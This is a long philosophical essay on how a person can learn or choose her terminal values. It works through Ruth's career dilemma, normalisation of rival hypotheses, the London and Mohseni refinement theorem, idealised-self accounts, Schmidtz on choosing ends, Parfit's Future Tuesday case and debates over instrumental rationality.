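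One response to the problem is to follow the theory one finds most probable and ignore the rest, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Ruth has no favourite, and if she came to think hypothesis 1 was 51% likely, the rule would require her to move home even if she stood to lose far more if hypothesis 2 were true. The result also depends on how finely she divides the hypotheses. If "company" covers a hundred slightly different views about which friends matter and how much, her favourite hypothesis might have a probability of less than 1%.

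The "common ground" approach relies on something that both theories value. Someone who is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty does can naturally give a unit of welfare the same value on both theories and measure beauty against it. Ruth could do something similar with back pain. Suppose hypothesis 1 implies that she would put up with ten years of back pain to live near her friends, and hypothesis 2 implies that she would put up with eight to do research. If a year of back pain is equally bad for her on both hypotheses, 10 and 8 are on the same scale. But someone who lived for research might mind back pain less than other people do, in which case the comparison fails. In ethics, the approach helps little when the theories are as different as utilitarianism and Kant's.

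In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest more boldly that there is a single scale of how choiceworthy an action is, and that rival theories disagree about where each action falls on it. Critics reply that the numbers on such a scale may be only a convenient way to represent a theory's rankings, in which case there is no further quantity for the theories to disagree about.

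Others rescale the theories to give them an equal say. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size on every theory. Ruth's 10 and 8 would both become 1, and so would her 10 and 80, leaving her with a tie either way. However, this rule can lead to a series of choices that is worse by the standards of every theory. Suppose she faces two choices in turn, and that the values of what she chooses add up:

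| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | 1 | 0 |
| First choice: B | 0 | 10 |
| First choice: C | 0 | −90 |
| Second choice: D | 0 | 1 |
| Second choice: E | 10 | 0 |
| Second choice: F | −90 | 0 |

In the first choice, hypothesis 2's numbers span 100 points and hypothesis 1's span only 1. After rescaling, B's advantage on hypothesis 2 shrinks to a tenth of a point, while A keeps its full point on hypothesis 1, so she chooses A. By the same reasoning, she then chooses D. Her total is 1 on each hypothesis, though B and E would have given her 10 on each. She ends up with less because C and F stretched the ranges, though she would never have chosen either.

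Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggested equalising the variance of each theory's values over all possible options, so that the scale does not shift from one choice to the next. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the variance depends on how much weight each one gets. There may be no principled way to set those weights. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation, like other rules that avoid comparing theories directly, sometimes prescribes a sequence of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the agent gives any credence. He had earlier defended My Favourite Theory but gave it up for this reason.

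Even a common scale can give strange results. If Ruth thought hypothesis 2 had only one chance in a thousand of being true, but its numbers were 1,250 times as large, the post would still score slightly higher. To avoid this, she could ignore very small probabilities or limit how large a utility can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports serious objections to both remedies in ethics. But it says a limit is more natural for a person's own good, because most good things matter less to someone the more of them she has.

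Ruth's case is also easier than the moral one because both of her hypotheses are about one person. Her past may therefore provide evidence about the scale, such as what she has given up for friends and for research. Using that evidence still requires something that has the same value to her whichever hypothesis is true.

### Refining an option

Ruth's options stayed the same while she learned about herself. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies a kind of learning in which the options change too, because the agent comes to describe them more finely. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange they have found. At first each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it, and thinks that whatever one gains the other must lose. On reflection, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds, and the baker that he wants the rind.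 "Divide the orange" turns out to cover one division that suits them both and another that suits neither.

The paper models this with a version of decision theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which acts and outcomes are both propositions and any proposition can split into more specific ones. Suppose that act A is the best an agent can see at present, with a value of U(A). On reflection, the agent distinguishes two versions of A, worth u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that it would have carried out the first version if it had done A without distinguishing them. The agent does not yet know these three numbers, but it has expectations about them. The *Refinement Reflection Principle* requires that its present value for A match those expectations:

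U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Here E is the average over everything the agent thinks it might discover. The agent must also think that u₁ and u₂ might differ, and that it might carry out either version if it didn't refine A. Under these conditions, London and Mohseni prove in Theorem 4 that the agent expects to do strictly better by refining A before it chooses. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater whenever they differ. By the reflection principle, the expected value of the weighted average of u₁ and u₂ is U(A), so the expected value of the larger one is greater than U(A).

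For example, suppose a man's best plan for Saturday is a walk. He values it at 10 because he is equally likely to end up walking with a friend, which is worth 14 to him, or alone, which is worth 6. Once he reflects and distinguishes the two, he can ring the friend and get 14, a gain of 4.

He gains this much only because he can pick which kind of walk he takes. If he can't influence whether his friend turns up, merely noticing that there are two kinds of walk leaves his plan worth 10. But if he can find out beforehand whether the friend is coming, and could instead see a film worth 9 to him, he will walk if the friend is coming and see the film if not. That plan is worth 1/2 × 14 + 1/2 × 9 = 11.5, a gain of 1.5. This is an ordinary case of Good's theorem.

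The man may not have learned anything about his values. If he always knew that he preferred company but hadn't thought of ringing anyone, he has found a new option. If he always knew that he could ring someone but had never considered whether he would enjoy the walk more with company, he has learned something about what he wants. He gains 4 either way, and the theorem does not distinguish the two cases. It also doesn't cover Ruth, whose options stay the same. So the result supports thinking harder about one's options in the light of one's values, which is broader than finding out what those values are.

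The reflection principle is also a strong assumption, and someone who reliably overrates grand plans does not satisfy it. She may think that hosting a large party is worth 10 but know from experience that, once she has worked through the details, she will value the possible versions at 7 on average. If she finds one version worth 9 and another worth 5, even the better one is worth less than her original 10. Working through the details may still make her better off, since she might now choose something else, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

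A more serious problem is that the reflection principle can hold even when the agent discovers nothing about what he values. Suppose a man likes two walks equally, each worth 10 to him, and a pill would raise the value of one to him by 4 and lower the other by 4, at random. The expected value of each walk stays at 10, so the principle holds, and the theorem implies an expected gain of 4 from taking the pill. But by his old values, the walk he prefers after the pill is still worth only 10, which he could have had without it. The theorem measures the gain by the agent's later values, so it supports reflection only if reflection reveals what the agent wants and doesn't just change it.

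### When to stop refining

London and Mohseni add a stopping rule much like Russell and Wefald's rule for computer programs. They assume that each refinement has the same cost and that the expected gain from the next one falls steadily towards zero. Under their Theorem 7, the agent should keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. If the expected gains are 4, 2, 1 and so on, and each refinement costs 1.5, the agent should refine twice, for a net gain of 3. If the first expected gain were less than 1.5, it should act without refining.

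The assumption of falling gains rules out cases where an agent stops too early because it looks only one step ahead. Such cases occur, for example, when noticing that an orange has several parts brings no benefit until the agent asks which part it wants.

The paper sums up its advice as "refine, then maximize". It claims that an agent who maximises its present utility function without refining it first is strictly dominated by one who refines. But "dominated" usually means worse however things turn out, and the theorem shows only that refining is better on average. The man might have discovered that his walk was worth 3 in one version and 2 in the other.

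### Conflicts that refinement can remove

An agent with several values can sometimes avoid putting them on a common scale by refining its options into more specific ones. Suppose someone who values honesty and kindness is deciding whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad. Telling him scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and staying silent scores 3 and 6, so the choice seems to depend on how she weighs honesty against kindness. But telling him could mean a careful private conversation, which scores 9 and 7, or an announcement at dinner, which scores 7 and −3. The private conversation scores higher than silence on both values, so she can choose it without weighing one against the other.

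London and Mohseni prove that this happens with some positive probability, so long as the agent does not rule out a range of outcomes in which one version is best on every count. They call this condition mild, and it is, but the probability could be tiny, and Ruth's friends may live far from any laboratory.

The paper also extends the argument to conflicts between people. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. If one player splits an act into two versions, both players may prefer the same version, and the worse one then drops out of play. So the total payoff in the best available equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player has reason to depart alone, goes up on average. This assumes that the new details could help or hurt both players together, so the paper excludes games such as chess and poker, whose rules prevent this. The result also doesn't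 guarantee that the players will reach the best equilibrium.

The benefit is larger when the arborist and the baker bargain over the orange. If the arborist wants only the seeds and the baker only the rind, each can get everything he wants, whereas splitting every part equally would give each only half of it. The gains are smaller if they turn out to care about the same parts.

### How a person would search

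Ruth still needs a way to find out which hypothesis is true. The simplest method is Hume's, in which she takes something she wants, asks what she wants it for, and repeats the question until she has no further answer. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky applies this to opponents of a gun ban, who may care about freedom as well as crime. They might want freedom for its own sake or for something else.

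People are not always good at answering such questions. Yudkowsky suspects that we don't store the whole history of how we came to value things, so we have to reconstruct it. Psychologists have found in experiments that people are often wrong about why they chose something. A person who has run out of answers may have reached something she wants for its own sake, or she may have forgotten why she wants it.

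A second method is to imagine cases that differ in only one respect, since it is easy to mistake a means for an end when the two nearly always go together. *Means and Ends* (Gloor, 2015) discusses biodiversity, which may be valuable because people and ecosystems depend on it, or because it gives scientists something to study. To see whether a person values it for itself, one can ask whether she would mind the extinction of a rare species of rodent that makes no difference to anything else. If she wouldn't, she probably wanted biodiversity for its benefits. If she would, she values something about it besides those benefits. The same method separates pain from its uses. Pain warns people of injury, but few would refuse a painless warning that worked equally well.

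Ruth could imagine making her discovery and seeing a colleague publish it first under his own name. If research then lost most of its appeal, she wanted recognition, and hypothesis 2 was wrong as she stated it. She could also imagine her friends moving abroad with her. If she would then take the post without hesitation, she was drawn home by the people, not the town.

These imagined cases can mislead. Someone thinking about the rodent may be reluctant because she sensibly doubts that its extinction would have no effects. Changing one factor at a time also assumes that each factor contributes separately, which is not true of Korsgaard's frying pans, so it is better to try combinations too.

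The broken-link test uses real news instead of imagined cases, so it requires less imagination. If someone who says she works only for the money inherits a fortune and is still working two years later, she probably wanted something else from the work as well. The wait matters because in the first week she may carry on out of habit, or give up something she will later miss. Ruth could arrange a small test of this kind by spending a summer at the laboratory before accepting the post.

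These methods are unlikely to show for certain which hypothesis is true, but they can make one more probable than the other. Ruth gains a good deal even from becoming 90% sure.

### What a person would want if fully informed

Ruth has no explicit utility function to consult, so it is unclear what would make one of her hypotheses true. A common answer is that a person's values are what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.

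The philosopher Peter Railton developed a version of this view in *Moral Realism* (1986). His character Lonnie is ill and miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons perfectly. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's situation. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself doesn't matter, because he isn't thirsty.

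Michael Smith similarly proposed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we have reason to do what our fully rational selves would want us to do in our actual circumstances. His example is a squash player who has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent with his racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the real player went near his opponent, he might lose control, so his rational self would advise him to leave. On these accounts, the ideal self advises the real person, who need not do what the ideal self would do.

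Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, explains that such accounts are attractive because they let a person be wrong about what she values without requiring values that exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Betty, for example, feels passionately about a cause but would lose interest if she realised she only wanted to impress her friend Beatrice. It seems reasonable to say the cause was never among her own values. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. If people value whatever they currently want, it is hard to describe either woman as mistaken.

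### Objections and replies

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the sense required. To compare the lives open to her, Ruth's ideal self would need to know what each is like from the inside, so she would have to experience them rather than read about them. But if she experiences them one after another, the earlier lives will affect what the later ones are like. Sobel gives the example of an Amish woman who knows nothing of the alternatives to her way of life. Someone who has already lived in a modern city can't find out what Amish life is like for a woman who has known nothing else. If the ideal self forgets each life before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end, recovering all those memories at once might distort her judgement.

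Sobel also pointed out that a vastly better-informed version of a person might see that person's ordinary life as we see life after severe brain damage. The better-informed version might then want the original person to die, but this would hardly show that the original person wanted to die.

The adviser model answers part of this. Lonnie-Plus has to consider what to want for someone with Lonnie's limitations, and his own distaste for such a life is not supposed to count, though it might still affect his advice. Another reply is to require less information. To choose between two jobs, Ruth needs to know what those jobs would be like for her, not what every possible life is like. This makes the problem of experiencing everything far smaller, but a defender still has to explain which information is relevant. The defender can't define it as whatever bears on Ruth's values if the account is supposed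 to determine those values.

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questioned the ideal self's authority. Taking in so much information would change a person's character as well as her beliefs, and Ruth might not recognise the resulting woman as someone entitled to speak for her. It is then unclear why that woman's wishes should settle what is good for Ruth. As a partial remedy, Rosati later suggested that the ideal conditions should be ones whose verdicts Ruth would care about when she is calm, awake and thinking normally. This gives Ruth some say in who advises her, but people who care about different conditions will get different kinds of adviser.

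Carlsmith had leaned towards this kind of account, and his criticisms mostly concern how to choose the idealising procedure. He imagines an ideal version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The mirrors are computing something no human can understand, and they are probably not conscious. The being insists that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. He can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

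His smaller examples are just as awkward. In one, a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. One could say that the novel would show her what she really values, or that it would brainwash her, and after reading it she would say the first. The pill raises the same problem, though a novel seems a more respectable way to change someone's values. If there were an independent fact about which life is better, one could check whether the novel led her towards it, but these accounts deny there is such a fact.

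The philosopher David Enoch had made a related point in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We trust someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch to tell us the time because they help her get it right. If there is no value for the ideal self to get right, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the ideal self's opinion. Sobel, by then defending accounts of this kind, replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information helps a person to see what she is choosing. Someone who wants an option because she misunderstands what it would be like doesn't really favour that option, so correcting her belief brings out her attitude towards the option as it really is. This is a good defence of giving Lonnie medical facts and letting Ruth see the laboratory, but a weaker defence of procedures that also remove conflicts between desires, or that remove desires because of where they came from. Carlsmith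 observes that most of the cases that make idealisation attractive require more than correcting a factual mistake.

Carlsmith considers three ways of picking the right procedure. First, a philosopher could name one, such as full information, and apply it to everybody, but someone who did not trust it might ask why it should bind her. Second, the procedure could be chosen by the person's actual attitudes, but the altruist may have no settled view about the novel. Third, it could be chosen by her idealised attitudes, but that is circular, because one must already have a procedure to know what they are.

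A defender can reply that different reasonable procedures will often agree. If Ruth would choose her friends after reading about both lives, after trying each, and after talking it over with people she trusts, the order of her experiences hardly matters. Where the procedures disagree, a defender could accept that her values are unsettled. Carlsmith's conclusion is close to this. He thinks people can make mistakes about the means to things they already value, and that they may choose to give some weight to what an ideal self would say. But he thinks nobody can leave every decision to that self. If trustworthy ways of reflecting lead Ruth to different answers, she will have to decide which kind of life to care about.

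## The view that reason also shapes and judges ends

If nothing in Ruth's past settles what she ultimately wants, she has to decide what to care about. On Hume's account, reason can help her decide only by correcting her beliefs. Many philosophers think it can do more. Some hold that people form their ends partly by reasoning, so deliberation can give a person a new terminal value. Others hold that an end can be irrational, or have no claim on the agent, even when she has her facts right and pursues it efficiently.

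### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what serves our ends, not about the ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai disagreed in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). He thought the hard part of a decision is often working out what one's ends are and how much each matters, because the ends compete or are too vague to act on.

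Suppose the doctor has a patient of 88 with a failing heart. Surgery would probably give him another year, most of it in hospital. Without surgery he would have a few months at home. She wants to do him good, but she can't tell which course would until she decides what his good consists of. If it is living as long as possible, she should recommend surgery. If it is living in a way he would choose, she should ask him, and he may prefer to go home.

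Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle allowed for this kind of thinking. Aristotle said that choices reveal a person's character better than actions do. Wiggins thought this made sense only if choice is broad enough to include different ways of specifying one's end, so that a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his misconceptions about that end.

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, denies that this amounts to deliberating about an end. Someone who wants exercise can wonder whether to run two miles or ride a stationary bicycle without wondering whether to exercise at all. Running is a *constitutive end*, meaning it is a way of getting exercise, not something that leads to it. Schmidtz is right about exercise, because the idea is already clear enough for running and cycling both to count. The doctor's end is less clear. Before she thought about it, there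 may have been no fact about whether she would count a year in hospital as doing the patient good. Once she has decided, her end is more definite, and a colleague who started with the same vague end may now want something different. London and Mohseni's arborist, by contrast, found out on reflection that he had wanted the seeds all along.

If the doctor chose between the two specifications by tossing a coin, her end would be definite, but she would not have reasoned her way to it. Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposed the better method of specifying an end so that it fits best with all of one's other ends. The doctor also values honesty and believes that people should run their own lives, so the specification that lets the patient choose fits better with her other ends. Richardson thought that trained perception helps a person notice which of her ends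 are at stake in a situation. His *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) argues at book length that people can determine even their final ends rationally.

The requirement that a person's ends fit together is a real but weak constraint. When two ends conflict, the person can restore the fit by giving up either one. A cruel man, for example, could make his ends fit together very well by getting rid of his last scruples.

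### Acquiring a new end

The doctor started with a vague end, but Kate, the teenager in Schmidtz's main example, starts with no particular end. She wants to do something with her life but doesn't know what. She concludes that surgery would give her the career she wants, goes to medical school, and comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal of settling on a career a *maieutic end*, from the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves such an end by coming to have other ends.

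Schmidtz argues that Kate can choose surgery in order to have a career and still pursue it as an end, rather than only as a means. This can sound contradictory, but her reasons for choosing an end may differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. He suggests that developing a love of writing may have helped him get a job at a research university, and that he may have known it would. It does not follow that he can write only for the sake of his career, or that he will lose interest in writing when he retires.

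Maieutic ends also differ from ordinary ends in what happens when they go away. If Kate operates only for the prestige and stops caring about prestige, she has no reason left to operate. But her teenage goal of settling on a career goes away once she achieves it, and losing that goal doesn't weaken her interest in surgery. The goal will come back only if she gives up surgery and longs for something new.

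Many careers would satisfy Kate's wish for a career, so she needs a way to choose among them. Schmidtz suggests that people have a broader end of finding things to live for, which they can achieve to varying degrees. Kate also enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so music will never give her the sense of competence she can get from surgery. A good end is difficult enough to absorb her without overwhelming her. Ending world hunger may be more important than coaching children's football, but a coach who watches his players improve may have more to live for than a campaigner who feels he is getting nowhere.

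An end can also affect a person's capacity to care about other things. Schmidtz imagines a chess grandmaster who is perfectly satisfied with his life but finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to find anything else important. If he ever tires of chess, he will have nothing. One can therefore criticise his choice even though he has no complaint about it.

Sometimes these considerations don't settle the matter. Someone buying a car may be unable to rank the last few models, and at some point buying any of them makes more sense than continuing to look. Kate may likewise have to pick a career and hope to grow into it.

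### Why it is useful to have ends

Harry Frankfurt argued in "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992) that it is useful to want some things for their own sake, because without such ends a person's activities would have no point and he would be bored. Schmidtz reports that Frankfurt imagined someone who could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thought a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a lesser end that required complex and varied activity. If he is right, people have reason to want ends partly for the sake of the activity of pursuing them, which reverses the usual relation between means and ends.

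In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock gives a computational reason for having goals, which applies to machines as well as people. In principle, an agent could do without goals if it put a value on every possible state of the world and worked out the best action in each. But even if only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world mattered, there would be about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. A real agent has to pick out a few features of the world worth changing and plan how to change them. Pollock's agent selects its goals by what it already values, so this explains why an agent needs goals but not where its values come from.

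Frankfurt thought that a person must already care about some things before he can ask what else to care about. Schmidtz agrees but adds that these starting concerns can change, just as people outgrow the childhood that prepared them for adulthood. He uses this idea to argue that a chain of reasons need not end at something the agent simply happens to want. In his example, Kate studies anatomy to be a good surgeon. She chose surgery to have a career, and wanted a career to have something to live for. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and she has to survive to be a surgeon. Her desire to survive began as an instinct, but now she also has a reason for it.

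The chain has become a circle, but Schmidtz thinks it is harmless because each link depends on facts. For example, the circle would break if having things to live for did not strengthen people's will to survive. But many circles would pass this test. The madman who wants to start a nuclear war has a demanding goal that may give him plenty to live for. Schmidtz claims only that final ends can be rational as choices, not that they are rational in themselves.

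### Whether a deeper end was there all along

A Humean can reply that Kate never acquired a new terminal value, because she always wanted a fulfilling life and surgery turned out to be her way of getting one. The wish for things to live for does seem to persist after someone chooses a career, so perhaps Kate performs surgery to satisfy that wish. Schmidtz answers that even this wish can end. Someone who is already fully occupied may turn down a new project that would give her a great deal to live for.

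A version of the broken-link test gives better evidence. Suppose that Kate, now forty, could retrain as an engineer, become exactly as devoted to engineering as she is to surgery, and earn slightly more. If she only wants a fulfilling life, she should accept. If she refuses because of what would happen to her patients, she cares about them for their own sake. If she changes her mind on hearing that a colleague would treat them just as well, she values their health rather than doing the surgery herself. People seem to care in this way about those they love. A couple may have a child because they want someone to love, but few parents would exchange their child for a small sum of money and another child they would love equally.

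The Humean could instead say that Kate has always had a single utility function that ranks whole lives, including what she comes to care about in each. But some function of this kind would fit anything she did, so the reply doesn't reveal what she wanted. The argument that everybody is selfish has the same fault. It is more informative to ask whether, at seventeen, she would have preferred surgery to every other career if she had known the facts and thought clearly. Some people would have, and they could have discovered this by reflecting. But Schmidtz thinks there is a limited amount to know about oneself at that age, and several careers might have suited Kate equally well. In that case, her devotion to surgery came from choosing and practising it.

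The Humean is still right that Kate's choice made sense because of something she already wanted. Schmidtz agrees, since he relies only on ordinary reasoning about means and ends.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), discusses people whose existing wants do not fully explain what they are trying to become. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music is worth caring about, although it bores her now. She would be disappointed if she came away with only a good mark. Yet she can't say exactly what she hopes to get from the music, because she would have to appreciate it already to know. Callard calls reasons like the student's *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value the person does not yet have.

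Callard wanted to avoid a dilemma. If the student's new value follows from her old ones, it is not really new, and if it doesn't, she seems to have no reason to acquire it. Callard answers that the value the student is growing towards can justify her efforts to acquire it. A Humean might say that the student already wants to care about whatever is worth caring about. She may, but that desire is too general to help her tell whether she is hearing a quartet properly. She has to rely on her growing understanding of music for that.

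But people can acquire bad values by the same steps. A recruit to a cult may also sense that the members have found something he can't yet see, and in a few years he may be sure of it. So although it can be rational to try to acquire a value one doesn't yet understand, one still needs some way to judge whether it is worth acquiring.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The best-known example of an end that seems irrational in itself comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those he will have on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. On Sunday he would rather schedule an agonising operation for Tuesday than have a mild pain on Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that it will hurt no less on a Tuesday. Since he has no false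 beliefs and chooses effective means, Hume could find nothing unreasonable in his preference. Parfit thought the man was irrational to prefer agony to mild pain merely because of the day, which is no reason to prefer it.

Sharon Street replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that such a man could be perfectly coherent. He would be very strange, but he would not be making a mistake by his own standards. She thought the example seems clearer than it is because people don't imagine the man in enough detail.

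In one version of the case, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he then regrets having scheduled the operation. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, summarizes Street's point that the earlier and later stages of the man are effectively in conflict. On Monday he might have to hide his telephone so that he can't cancel the operation the next morning. He has ordinary reasons to wish he were different, since he keeps undoing his own plans. But Chappell objects that such a drastic change of preferences complicates the example.

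We can better test whether the indifference itself is irrational by imagining that the man's preferences over his whole life stay the same all week. On Tuesday the operation hurts terribly, but he doesn't regret his choice, and he books the next one for a Tuesday too. His plans no longer conflict, so the only remaining objection is that the line he draws is arbitrary. A physicist would want very good evidence before accepting a law of gravity with an exception for Tuesdays, and one might hold ends to a similar standard. But physicists prefer simple laws partly because they think such laws are more likely to be true. If there is no truth about what the man should ultimately care about, as Street believes, simplicity can't help him find it. Many ordinary ends are arbitrary too. A football fan can want her team to win without thinking it deserves to win more than any other.

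A better argument for Parfit's side starts from the man's own concerns. He minds Wednesday's pain because of how it will feel. Tuesday's pain will feel the same, so his reason for avoiding pain on Wednesday is also a reason to avoid it on Tuesday. This argument doesn't work against the fan, because she never supported her team for a quality that all teams share. The man could reply that he cares about how pain feels only on the other six days. Parfit would say that this is no reason, while Street would say that it could be one for a person very unlike us. Neither can appeal to experience, since nobody has met such a person. Anyone who sides with Parfit needs a standard that applies to the man even if he has no motive to accept it.

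### Korsgaard's argument

Some Humeans say that reason requires only that people take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), Korsgaard (2008) asks what gives this rule its authority.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, introduces the problem with the king in *The Little Prince*, who boasts that even the stars obey him. When the little prince asks him to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to do so at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody disobeys this king, because he commands only what is going to happen anyway, but nobody is guided by him either. Korsgaard thinks that the Humean rule about means is in danger of being like his commands. As Hubin sets it out, her argument runs roughly as follows:

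1. A rule can guide people only if they could break it.
2. If a person's ends are simply whatever she pursues, she can't break the rule about means. Someone who says she wants to get fit but watches television every evening must have wanted television more, so she did what the rule required.
3. The Humean must therefore distinguish a person's ends from what she pursues. Her ends could be what she has reason to want, or they could be what she "really" wants.
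4. If they are what she has reason to want, then reason already judges ends. If they are what she really wants, the Humean has to add that she ought to pursue what she really wants even when something else tempts her, and this is a requirement about ends.

Korsgaard concludes that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they are required to have. She thinks both requirements come from the agent's autonomy.

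Hubin thinks a person's ends are easy to distinguish from her behaviour. In his example, Amelia wants to get on with her overbearing mother but keeps making remarks that start arguments. She makes the remarks voluntarily, but she doesn't want the arguments, so her own ends give her a reason to stop. Behaviour alone would also be a poor guide to ends. A man at a spa who pays a dollar for each move as he goes from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, the pool and back behaves much like the driver who circles endlessly between Memphis, New York and Chicago, but the man at the spa is enjoying his evening.

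It is harder to explain why Amelia ought to pursue what she wants. Hubin presents the difficulty as three claims, which together imply that reason never recommends anything:

- Reason recommends an action only because the action serves the agent's ends.
- Ends can't give an agent reason to take the means unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Ultimate ends are neither rational nor irrational in themselves.

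Korsgaard keeps the second claim, and so concludes that there must be requirements on ends. Hubin rejects it, using an analogy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A parking regulation is legally valid because a council made it under powers granted by some higher law. These powers trace back to a basic rule for recognising laws, which people simply accept. Hart said this basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, because it is the test of validity. Saying that we assume its validity would be like saying that we assume, without proof, that the standard metre bar in Paris is the right length. Hubin thinks ultimate ends play a similar role in rational choice. On his view, calling an action rationally advisable just means that it is suitably related to what the agent wants for its own sake, and her wanting it needs no further support.

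This is a good answer to the charge that the Humean rule has no foundation, but it leaves "rationally advisable" as a rather weak recommendation. Someone can agree that the law requires an action and still wonder whether to do it, and on Hubin's view the same is true of an action that serves one's own ends. He says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them. Stephen Finlay concedes more in *Against All Reason?* He looks for a version of the instrumental rule that people could violate but could also reasonably be expected to follow. He finds none and concludes that there is no such rule of reason. He thinks desires alone can explain why people need to take the means to their ends.

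Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, points out a problem with Korsgaard's conclusion. If people have reason to take the means only to ends they should have, it is hard to explain what is rational about reasoning well towards a bad end. A burglar who brings the right tools seems more rational in one respect than one who leaves them at home, even though neither should commit burglary. A similar problem arises when people act against their better judgement. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, argues that choosing an end does not commit a person to endorsing it. A man who has decided to have a cigarette, even though he thinks he shouldn't smoke, can still reason well or badly about how to find a lighter.

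### Taking the means or dropping the end

A satisfactory rule would find fault with the forgetful burglar without giving him a reason to burgle. The repaired rule, under which a student who can pass only by cheating may give up on passing instead, would do this. Philosophers call it the *wide-scope* reading, and John Broome is its best-known defender. The two readings differ in how much of the sentence the "ought" covers:

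Narrow scope: If you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then you ought [to intend M].

Wide scope: You ought [to intend M, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E].

Broome treats the wide-scope rule as a requirement of rationality, and whether anyone has reason to be rational as a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* illustrates the rule with a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He ought to intend the murder on the narrow-scope reading, but on the wide-scope reading he can comply by intending the murder, giving up his intention to stay in power, or ceasing to believe that the murder is necessary.

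These don't seem equally rational. If the ruler dropped his belief only because it was inconvenient, he would be guilty of wishful thinking. A defender can answer that a separate requirement to believe what the evidence supports already rules out wishful thinking, so the rule about means and ends doesn't have to.

The problem is harder if the ruler can't change his belief or his intention to stay in power. He can then obey the rule only by intending to kill his rival. If he ought to obey the rule, and people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, then he ought to intend the murder after all. One response is to deny that people always ought to take the necessary means to an end they ought to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. If he accepts,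 he will probably never write the review, so arguably he should decline.

Michael Bratman responds differently. He thinks people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves, and that someone who can't revise an end is not governing himself in that part of his life. The ruler would then have no reason to be coherent about staying in power. But if he doesn't know that he is unable to give up power, and decides on the murder after long and careful thought, he does seem to be governing himself, so the problem returns. Broome's version avoids the conclusion more easily, because a requirement of rationality need not be something the ruler ought to obey. But then being irrational may not give him any reason to change.

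The wide-scope reading weakens the advice to follow one's terminal values. Suppose Kate learns that she can become a leading surgeon only if she hardly sees her children for the next ten years. The wide-scope reading requires only that she not go on intending to be a leading surgeon while refusing to do what she believes it takes. She could meet that requirement by working the hours or by settling for being an ordinary surgeon who sees more of her children. If she wants to be a leading surgeon but has never intended to become one, she can refuse the hours without being incoherent. She should also consider whether she would keep up the hours. If she would give up after five years, she may be in Professor Procrastinate's position, and would do better not to begin.

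Giving up an end for good usually takes longer than changing an intention. Schmidtz observes that people often acquire ends gradually, by habit, and may have to grow out of them the same way. Hubin thinks that giving up an end can be worth the trouble even on a Humean view. Suppose Amelia will never have a healthy relationship with her mother, but as long as she wants one for its own sake, she keeps spending time on it and neglects everything else she cares about. She then has reason to try to stop wanting it, because keeping this end prevents her from achieving her others, even though it is not irrational in itself.

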